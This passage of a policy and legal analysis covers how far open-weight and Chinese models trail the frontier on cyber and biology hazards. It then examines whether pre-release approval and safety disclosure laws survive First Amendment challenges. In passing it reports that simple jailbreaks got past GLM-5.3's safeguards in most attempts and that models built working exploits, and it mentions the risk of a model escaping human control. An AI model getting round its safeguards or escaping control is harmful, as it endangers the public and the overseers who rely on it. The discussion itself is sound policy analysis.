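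Other estimates also put the United States far ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, use chip sales and satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that its working chips equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a possible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Their central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

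Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite having less computing power, so more computing power does not automatically produce a longer lead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap in general ability of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. If the American advantage were making research nearly twice as fast and rivals learned nothing from American models, the gap should have grown faster.

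Chip controls help preserve the gap in computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, and find that the controls restrict its most important ways of catching up. Smuggling weakens the controls, though probably not decisively. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. Legal exports could weaken the controls more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A decision on that scale would probably matter more to the American lead than a 30-day review.

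Rivals can also copy American work, and Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by stealing model weights, learning secret methods or distilling American models (training on their outputs). A rival cannot easily distil a model that it cannot yet use, so a review before release may delay the rival too, in which case the table exaggerates the lost lead. A rival that stole the weights, however, would have the model during the review, before the developer's own customers did.

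### How to tell whether a rule has cost a country its lead

No American law yet requires a safety review before an AI model is released, so nobody can directly measure how much of its lead the United States would lose under one. If Congress passed such a law, researchers would need to know when each model was finished as well as when it was released. If the gap between American and Chinese releases narrowed by the length of the review and then stopped narrowing, the rule would have delayed products without slowing development. If the gap between finished models kept shrinking with each generation, the rule might be causing the country to lose its technical lead.

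A single strong Chinese model would prove very little. The five leads in the table range from 64 to 175 days without any such rule, so ordinary variation could easily hide a 30-day loss. Researchers would need to run the same tests on several generations of models, preferably with questions that developers had not seen. They would also have to allow for chip exports, distillation and companies' voluntary pauses. A comparison with exempt developers would help, as would evidence that companies had moved training abroad because of the rule.

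Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones can differ by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks, found that open models were roughly 8–10 months behind on tests with private questions but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or similar ones. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, on a different index from the one Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5 when it appeared. A politician could cite different results to argue that America is comfortably ahead or has almost been caught.

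### Why the gap depends on the hazard

Whether foreign models make a testing rule useless depends on how soon someone can download a model with the particular ability the test is meant to catch, not on the models' general ability. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. A 90-day review would take up about half of that gap, but it could take up all of the gap in general ability.

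The British government's testers found a similar range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months before it on 70 short tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it did only as well as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because that test used fewer networks.

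Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much an open-weight model's lag can depend on the hazard tested. In general ability it was about two months behind when its weights came out in November. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three new simulated networks it did about as well as a closed model from June, about five months earlier. Moonshot may have caused part of the difference. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits (attacks on particular software flaws) and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights.

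Biological risks are harder to assess. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the hazardous tasks it received. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. A regulator would need a separate estimate for each hazard, and so far the estimates for cybersecurity are much better than the others.

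These gaps limit how much harm a review can prevent by withholding a model. If harm from a new ability would otherwise be spread evenly over two years, and an equivalent open-weight model arrives after six months, withholding the first model can prevent at most a quarter of the harm, unless people use the six months to prepare.

### Using a short lead

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its Mythos Preview model before wider release, through Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks on its own. Amodei had estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, Axios reported, so the head start was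 somewhat shorter than he expected.

The open model was still useful to attackers because they could get help from it that a closed model refused to give. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time but failed against Claude's. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

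For software, Glasswing is quite a good answer to Castro's encryption argument, since attackers get less from a model if defenders have already fixed the flaws it would find. But it supports early access for defenders more than delay itself. A review that locked everyone out for 90 days would waste most of the defenders' head start.

Defenders need to deliver repairs faster as well as find more flaws. Developers often publish a repair before it reaches users, and an attacker can study it to discover the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, and a victim would only have had to load a web page. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a flood of serious vulnerability disclosures in October that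 strained security teams, though he thinks the strain may show that the system is working. The reply is weaker for biological threats, because a few months may be enough to repair a browser but are much less likely to be enough to develop a vaccine.

### Chinese rules and common tests

Chinese developers already have to complete registration before they launch a public AI service, which weakens the claim that an American review would burden only American companies. The registration requirement does less to answer the worry about dangerous models from abroad. Forbes describes China's system as deeply tied to information control, and Z.ai was still able to release GLM-5.3 with safeguards that attackers could easily bypass.

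Countries could instead agree to run the same tests for a few shared dangers. If both governments reviewed models for 30 days, the gap between their developers would stay about the same, and neither country could gain by skipping the review. AISI has shown that running the same tests is technically feasible by giving American and Chinese models the same cyber tasks. But it planned to test Kimi K3 only after Moonshot published the weights, when a bad result could help defenders prepare but no longer stop the release. A common test before release would require Chinese developers to give testers early access, and both governments would have to agree on what happens to a model that fails.

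## Whether approval before release is a prior restraint on speech

If American officials could block the release of a model that failed a safety test, its developer could sue, and would probably argue that the block was a prior restraint. Courts apply the First Amendment most strictly when officials stop speech before anyone has heard it. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI models, and because there is no approval law to challenge yet, lawyers have to argue from cases about films, newspapers, encryption and social media.

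### Why a ban in advance is harder to defend than a penalty

Prosecutors who charge a magazine with printing something illegal have to prove their case in public, and readers can judge the material in the meantime. If the magazine needs permission to publish, an official decides, often in private, and the public may never find out what was withheld. Refusing is also the safer choice for the official, as it is for regulators of medicines. Even a temporary restraint can do damage, because news and political argument lose much of their value within weeks.

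In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court set a "heavy presumption" against any system of prior restraint. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how Congress could lawfully restrict dangerous AI, distinguishes two kinds of prior restraint. A classic prior restraint forbids a publication outright, as when a judge orders a newspaper not to print a story. An administrative prior restraint is a licensing scheme, under which people may speak only after an official gives permission.

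The government almost never wins a case about a classic prior restraint. In 1971 it tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study, and lost. Mark and Scher take their test from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion in that case. Under that test, the government can block publication only if it would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject, so no higher court reviewed the order.

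A licensing scheme has a better chance of being upheld if its procedures restrain the officials who run it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a scheme that required a state board to approve films before cinemas could show them, because the scheme lacked safeguards. Drawing on *Freedman* and related cases, Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing law needs: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A permit scheme that takes no account of what people want to say, such as one for events in a public park, does not need all four.

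The government bears the burden of justifying a prior restraint, which conflicts with the idea, under consideration at the White House in May 2026, that developers should have to prove their models safe. Congress could instead require developers to supply test results but make the agency show a judge why release would be dangerous. Secret criteria would be harder to defend, because a developer that needed approval under them would have a strong complaint about unclear standards. The possibly classified process in the June 2026 order may cause little legal trouble while the framework is voluntary.

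### Whether code and model weights count as speech

American courts first faced this question over encryption. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and export rules required a licence to publish it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that source code, the text that programmers write, can be expressive, because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion and the government changed its rules, so the decision is not binding.

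Other courts agreed that code is speech but gave it less protection. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) contrasts *Bernstein* with *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it applied a less strict test because the export rules concerned what the code did. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit found that code can be both functional and expressive, and upheld the use of a copyright law against a program that unlocked DVDs. By 2022 the government was conceding in court that code written for people to read is expressive, and it still won. A developer can therefore establish that code is speech and still lose the case.

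Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, since engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect the weights, the model's trained parameters, since nobody debates trillions of parameters one by one and the numbers control a machine rather than inform a person. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to which the *Bernstein* court did not extend its protection.

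That reading of the cases is sensible, but it may not help a regulator much. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) recalls that Minnesota taxed newspapers' bulk use of paper and ink, argued that it was not regulating their speech, and lost in the Supreme Court. People don't read ink for its ideas any more than they read model weights for theirs, but a government that controls the ink can control the newspaper. If an agency blocked the release of a model's weights because of the answers people would get from the model, a judge could hardly avoid asking whether those answers are speech.

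### Whether outputs count as speech

Barthold's main argument is based on the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it overturned a bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop. The Court reasoned that if sellers had to answer for every book they stocked, they would stock fewer, and the public would lose access to legal books. Barthold concludes that Americans have a right to receive information from a language model, and that the government cannot get around this right by pressuring the developer.

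The other argument is that the developer's own choices are speech. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited social media companies' power to remove or demote posts. A majority of the justices said that choosing and arranging other people's posts is itself expressive. Barthold argues that an AI company makes similar editorial choices when it selects training data, sets training goals and decides what a model should refuse to do. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, people blamed Google, which then changed the product.

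Barthold admits that this part of *Moody* was not strictly necessary to the result, because the Court sent both cases back for lower courts to redo their analysis. In the Florida case, which is still going, the trial judge refused in June 2026 to rule for either side without a trial, but Masnick (2026) reports on Techdirt that the judge again treated content moderation as protected.

The argument from the reader's right is the stronger of the two. An AI developer never sees most of what its model will generate, whereas a newspaper editor can read an article before printing it. In reply, Barthold cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the organisers of a Boston parade kept their First Amendment protection although they let nearly everyone march. The comparison is persuasive for broad choices, such as training a model to refuse to help with bombs, but less so for the wording of one answer about tax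 law, which nobody at the company chose. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, avoids this difficulty by arguing that courts have never required a human author. They have protected recipes, instruction manuals and the interactive scenes of video games because these communicate something to the people who use them.

Atkinson and colleagues argue that a language model's output isn't speech, because speech requires a speaker who intends to communicate. A model predicts which fragment of text is likely to come next, so on their view it doesn't mean anything by the result. They conclude that listeners have no right to the output as speech either. They limit the argument to large general-purpose models and allow that an output might qualify as speech if the developer directed the model to produce that particular message.

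Peter Salib takes the same side in a law review article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Mark and Scher draw on it to distinguish AI models from corporations. The Supreme Court protects corporate speech because a corporation is an association of citizens who have rights, but a language model has no members whose rights could extend to it.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, raised a related doubt in a separate concurring opinion. She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform leaves it to a language model to decide which posts are hateful and remove them. Her concurrence is not law, and her question concerned a model that removes other people's posts, which is quite different from a chatbot that answers a user.

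The argument from intention is fairly strong against giving machines rights, which hardly anyone in this debate proposes. It is weaker against a reader's right to receive what a machine produces. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, points out that the recipients won in *Lamont* even though the senders were foreign governments with doubtful rights. The comparison is imperfect because people wrote the propaganda in that case. But a tenant can learn from a chatbot's explanation of eviction law whether or not there was any intention behind it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect outputs as a human user's speech, amplified by a tool, without treating the model as a speaker.

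### What judges have said since 2025

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, left the question open. A mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who took his own life after months of intimate exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She criticised the company for comparing chatbots with other protected media without explaining how they were alike.

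Courthouse News reported that Conway had said language models are not speech, which overstates what the judge held. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman is scathing about the court's reasoning. He argues that words strung together are obviously speech, and that the court could sensibly have asked only whose speech they were. FIRE urged an immediate appeal, but the parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

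Conway also let the mother's product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction could help defenders of safety testing, who can describe a model's ability to break into computers as a matter of design. Goldman calls the distinction illusory because an app's design is part of what it expresses. Dobson Santiago accepts it but concedes that it is hardest to apply to a companion chatbot, whose alleged defect is what it tells a lonely teenager. The distinction should be easier to apply to a model that attacks a network.

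Other courts have hinted at answers without settling the matter. Barthold lists two 2025 rulings, one from the Ninth Circuit and one from North Carolina, that used Barrett's question. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a California judge refused to block a law on personalised feeds for children, calling such feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a case about a false accusation that ChatGPT generated, a Georgia judge instead treated the text much as if a publisher had printed it. OpenAI won, but the judge applied ordinary defamation law, including its First Amendment protections.

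A Minnesota case may give a clearer answer on whether AI outputs are speech. In May 2026 the state banned tools that turn pictures of real people into sexual images. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, calling the law a "content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression", CBS News reported. In September the trial judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and left the First Amendment question open, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). xAI had waited until five days before the law was due to take effect, and the judge thought a company that truly feared such harm would have sued sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). A federal appeals court nevertheless put the law on hold,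 according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, but the hold is not a final ruling on the speech question.

xAI is also challenging Colorado's AI law, and a judge temporarily halted enforcement in April 2026. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, which was still at an early stage in July, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*.

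### Whether a rule targets expression or function

If a court decides that a model or its outputs are speech, it next asks whether the rule singles out ideas or topics. A rule that does is content-based and faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a law that is substantially related to it and leaves people other ways to communicate. Atkinson and colleagues add that, even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harm is real and not conjectural.

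Safety tests could fall on either side of the line between conduct and speech. A test of whether a model can break into a practice network measures what the model does, and the text it produces is mostly commands to a computer. Other tests check whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, which is information a person could read. Mark and Scher regard blocking such instructions as closer to regulating conduct than to censorship, but they admit that instructions are still speech and that a court might well apply strict scrutiny.

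The government can sometimes pass even that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American group from teaching organisations the government had designated as terrorist how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court did not require proof that the organisations were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the reasoning extends quite well to the danger that a model would help someone build a biological weapon, but less well to the danger that a model might escape human control, which some judges would find too abstract.

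When they wrote their paper in September 2025, they could say that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger now, after the July incident at AISI and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. A government lawyer could now present a judge with specific abilities instead of a forecast, at least for cybersecurity.

### Why releases are easier to restrict than research

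Mark and Scher conclude that requiring approval before a model's release would probably be lawful with proper safeguards, even if courts protect AI development or outputs as speech. They note that since *Bernstein*, judges have often upheld rules on software because of what the software does, such as registration for sellers of automated trading advice and limits on files for making untraceable guns. Judges upheld these rules without agreeing on whether the software was speech.

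Classifying AI research would be far harder to defend. A scientific paper is plainly a communication between people, and courts have long protected academic freedom. An order not to publish one would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. In the hydrogen bomb case, the government could point to a weapon whose effects everybody knew. Research that might help someone build a dangerous model several years later poses no such direct and immediate harm. Classifying the research would not be enough by itself either, because the Pentagon Papers were classified and the government still had to ask a court to stop the New York Times from publishing them.

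Mark and Scher work at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They call both approval and classification sound policies but decline to say that Congress should put them first. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech, and they advise legislators to assume a high level of protection. That advice deserves some weight because they would like approval to survive a legal challenge.

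Mark and Scher expect administrative law to cause more trouble than the First Amendment for approval of releases, though not for classified research. An agency would need clear authority from Congress. It might then spend up to 90 days on White House review of a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days on public comment and up to 90 days on a second review. That is as much as 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. The delay also affects the free speech question, because a licensing scheme needs clear standards and a cyber benchmark can go out of date within months. Mark and Scher think Congress should shorten the procedure.

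### Three rules compared

The table applies these doctrines to three hypothetical rules, assuming that a court gives a model's outputs at least some protection. If the outputs had no protection, all three rules would be much safer from a free speech challenge.

| Rule | Can officials hold back a release? | Test a court would probably apply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cyber test, no veto | No | Intermediate scrutiny at most | Officials might use a bad score to threaten the developer |
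| Approval within 90 days, with published criteria and an appeal | Yes, temporarily or after a refusal | Intermediate scrutiny if the criteria concern function; strict scrutiny if they concern information | It delays many safe models to catch a few dangerous ones |
| Approval only for politically neutral models | Yes, because of the views in their outputs | Strict scrutiny | Officials decide which views are balanced |

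The cyber test is hardly a prior restraint. The developer has to finish the test before release, but it controls how long that takes and may release the model whatever the score. Requiring the developer to send the result to the government raises a separate question about compelled speech. Officials would also have to be careful about how they used a bad score. The commission in *Bantam Books* had no power to ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, and the Supreme Court treated this as censorship because of the threats behind the lists. An agency that privately threatened a developer to make it withdraw a model could create the same problem, even without a formal veto.

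The 90-day approval rule is a licensing scheme, and whether it survived a court challenge would depend heavily on the details. It would have all four safeguards on paper if it covered only cyberattacks and weapons, published its criteria, allowed a model's release when the agency missed the deadline, and made the agency justify any refusal to a judge. The court would need a deadline too, because a developer whose model will be obsolete in months gains little from an appeal that takes a year.

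The approval requirement's weak point is the number of harmless models it would delay. In the earlier example, in which 2% of models are dangerous, reviewing every model would hold back 49 safe ones for each dangerous one. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government could argue that finding the dangerous model justifies those delays. Under strict scrutiny, a judge would ask about narrower methods, such as a quick screening test for all models and a long review only for those that did badly. The judge might also ask what the last 60 days of a 90-day review achieved that the first 30 did not. A 30-day review would be easier to defend, for much the same reasons that it did better in the comparison of costs and benefits.

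A developer could also object that safety training changes more than dangerous behaviour. Mark and Scher acknowledge evidence that standard training methods leave models with political biases and that safety training can make some of these worse. Courts have often accepted laws that affect speech as a side effect of pursuing another aim. The objection would be much stronger if officials used the review to ask for a different political slant.

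The neutrality rule makes that demand explicitly, and it is by far the most vulnerable of the three to legal challenge. It regulates the content of political speech, so the government could not claim to be regulating what the model does. Deadlines and appeals would not fix this, because they would only make officials decide faster. A judge can check whether a model broke into a practice network, but there is no accepted measure of whether an answer about abortion is neutral. In *Moody* the justices also rejected the idea that a government may force a company to carry more of some views and less of others because it considers private speech unbalanced.

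The government's best defence would be Atkinson and colleagues' argument that the outputs of general-purpose models are almost never speech. Barthold asks conservatives and liberals to imagine their opponents holding the power over outputs that this would give the government. That is a good reason not to deny outputs all protection, but it is a weak objection to the cyber test, which a court could uphold even if it treated every chatbot answer as speech. Legislators who want safety reviews to survive in court should leave out any requirement of political neutrality, since even one clause about balance would give developers a much stronger case against the whole law.

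## Whether compulsory safety disclosures are compelled speech

A disclosure duty leaves a developer free to release its model, so it is not a prior restraint, but it requires the developer to publish information it might prefer to keep private. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and companies can rely on it too. A court could therefore strike down parts of California's SB 53.

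The classic cases of compelled speech involve beliefs. The Supreme Court has held that New Hampshire could not make drivers display "Live Free or Die" on their number plates, and that Florida could not make newspapers print replies from politicians they had criticised. Laws requiring tax returns and accident reports also make people state things, but few judges regard them as a threat to free speech. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a ruling on drug prices, quotes another appeals court's remark that there are "literally thousands" of such rules. The dispute over AI disclosures is largely about whether they are more like these routine reports or the statements in the classic cases.

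### The three standards

In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe the three standards courts use to judge compelled disclosures. Two are named after 1980s Supreme Court cases about advertising.

| Standard | When a court applies it | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law rarely survives |
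| *Central Hudson* | To commercial speech, especially where *Zauderer* does not fit | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Either side can win |
| *Zauderer* | To commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, and no unjustified or undue burden | Most disclosure laws survive |

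A judge first decides whether the speech is commercial. Advertising is the clearest example, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, also counts information about an actual or potential sale, such as a list of ingredients. If the speech is commercial, the judge then decides whether it is factual and uncontroversial enough for *Zauderer* to apply. Some judges would use *Zauderer* only for disclosures that correct misleading advertising, and *Central Hudson* would then apply to nearly everything else.

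The choice of standard matters because the government almost always loses under strict scrutiny, while cases under *Central Hudson* can go either way, as *Stolfi* shows. The Oregon law in that case required drug manufacturers to report 12 kinds of information when they raised certain prices sharply, including their reasons for the increase. The trial judge applied *Central Hudson* and struck the requirement down. On appeal, two judges applied the same standard and upheld it. The third thought a company's explanation of its pricing was not commercial speech and would have struck that part down under strict scrutiny, but accepted the duty to report prices and sales revenue.

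### How the courts became less deferential

Judges usually reviewed factual disclosures by businesses under *Zauderer*, but that began to change with *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring crisis pregnancy centres to make disclosures about their services. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the disclosures concerned abortion, a controversial topic.

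In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain content. According to FIRE's *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the reports had to cover subjects such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The trial court had let the law stand under the legal standard for advertising, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny. It suggested that a state could make a company disclose its existing moderation policies, but not its opinions on how to treat politically disputed speech.

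In 2024 the same court blocked another California requirement, which would have made online services report on the risks their products posed to children. It again applied strict scrutiny, because businesses would have had to give opinions about harmful content and then reduce children's exposure to it. But in March 2026 the court reversed much of an injunction against the same child safety law. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), a privacy group's account, reports that the judges criticised the trade association NetChoice for bringing broad challenges without enough analysis or evidence.

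Scientific disagreement can also make a disclosure controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let the city of Berkeley require phone shops to warn that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines, because the warning did not force shops to take sides in a heated political dispute. The court later rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. These cases matter for frontier AI because experts disagree about the danger even when they accept the same test results.

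In the latest ruling, on climate disclosures, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court held on 9 November 2026 that two other requirements probably violated the First Amendment. One was to report indirect emissions from sources companies do not own or control, such as suppliers, and the other was to report climate-related financial risk.

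FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026) explained that the judges at the January hearing had tried to separate standardised facts from accounts that depend on a company's judgement. That distinction fits the financial risk reports well. It fits indirect emissions less well, because those are figures too, and a legislature would be unwise to assume that a disclosure duty is safe from legal challenge because it requires a number.

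### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, is the first AI transparency law to face a serious test of this kind. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists in full. Developers must give the sources and approximate size of their datasets and say whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. They must also explain how the data serves the system's purpose and why they cleaned or modified it.

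xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argued that California was trying to influence its models' opinions by exposing the data behind them, and pointed to a passage in the legislative record about biased data.

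On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they would help people decide which model to use. The passage about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Bernal accepted that some customers might choose a model for political reasons, but said others might want to know whether a developer had trained it on suitable medical data. He also rejected the vagueness argument for now, noting that xAI claimed not to know what "dataset" meant but used the word easily throughout its complaint.

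Bernal was inclined to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* standard because the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" under *Central Hudson* but had not shown that it was likely to win. Later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that California had demanded more than it needed. The state would also need a better reason than satisfying consumers' curiosity.

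xAI's trade secrets argument could help its free speech claim if the disclosures told rivals a great deal and customers very little. That is possible, because an expert competitor could learn something from a list of datasets that would mean nothing to most users. But the company did not provide much evidence. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of its "generalizations and hypotheticals". Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a group that supports the law. Their compliance suggests that the law is workable, though it does not show that the state may impose it.

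### The appeal

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn Bernal's decision. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, summarises the company's main arguments and replies to them. xAI contends that commercial speech covers only proposals to do business, and that it has no economic reason to publish the summaries. The brief answers that tobacco companies have no economic reason to publish health warnings either. This is a good reply, since a disclosure law would achieve little if it covered only what companies wanted to say anyway.

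xAI also compares AB 2013 with the social media law that the Ninth Circuit blocked. The brief replies that a description of training data is more like an ingredient label than an opinion on hate speech, and that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients when it argued that they were trade secrets. The comparison works for most of the 12 topics. It is weakest for the duty to explain why a developer cleaned its data, because a developer may have removed material it considered hateful or false, and the explanation could then reveal a political judgement.

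Not all free speech groups support xAI. The Knight Institute's brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), sides with California and argues for a relaxed standard when a law promotes accurate information about a product. The institute gives weight to the public's interest in receiving information, as opponents of content rules do when they defend a reader's right to a chatbot's answers.

The Ninth Circuit scheduled argument for 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by early December. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the most lenient standard. If the court adopts strict scrutiny for factual disclosures, SB 53 will be in serious difficulty too. Courts in New York and Illinois, which are outside the Ninth Circuit, could rule differently. Two of California's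 supporters told Transformer that they thought xAI would probably lose. But if the state won under *Central Hudson*, xAI could still return to the trial court with better evidence.

### Three duties in a frontier AI law

AB 2013 concerns the data used to train a model, while SB 53 concerns the dangers the model might pose. A court could well accept AB 2013 and object to parts of SB 53. The table compares how courts in the Ninth Circuit would probably treat three duties that a frontier AI law might impose.

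| Duty | What a developer might have to publish | Closest comparison | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State which tests it ran | The names and dates of its cyber tests, with the scores | Training data summaries; a company's own emissions | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*, with a good chance of surviving |
| Publish its safety plan | Its procedures for testing and restricting models | A social media company's existing policies | Similar if the plan describes the developer's own practice; riskier if the state dictates its views |
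| Give an opinion on catastrophic risk | A judgement that its model is unlikely to cause mass deaths | Child-risk reports; climate-related financial risk reports | Strict scrutiny is a serious possibility |

A list of tests is the easiest disclosure to defend because others can check it. A business choosing a model for its computer network has an obvious use for the results, which connects the disclosure to a sale. That connection is weaker for tests for biological weapons risks, since the likely victims are not customers. But courts have accepted disclosures that protect people other than the buyer. The brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites a decision upholding labels that told buyers a product contained mercury and how to dispose of it safely.

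The safety plan is harder to classify. If a developer already restricts dangerous models, describing how it does so is a statement of fact. If it has no plan, the law makes it write one, and the child-risk ruling suggests that judges may object when a company has to form opinions about harm and act on them. SB 53 gives developers considerable freedom over the plan's contents, which helps the state's case. xAI's safety framework is dated the day after the company sued over AB 2013.

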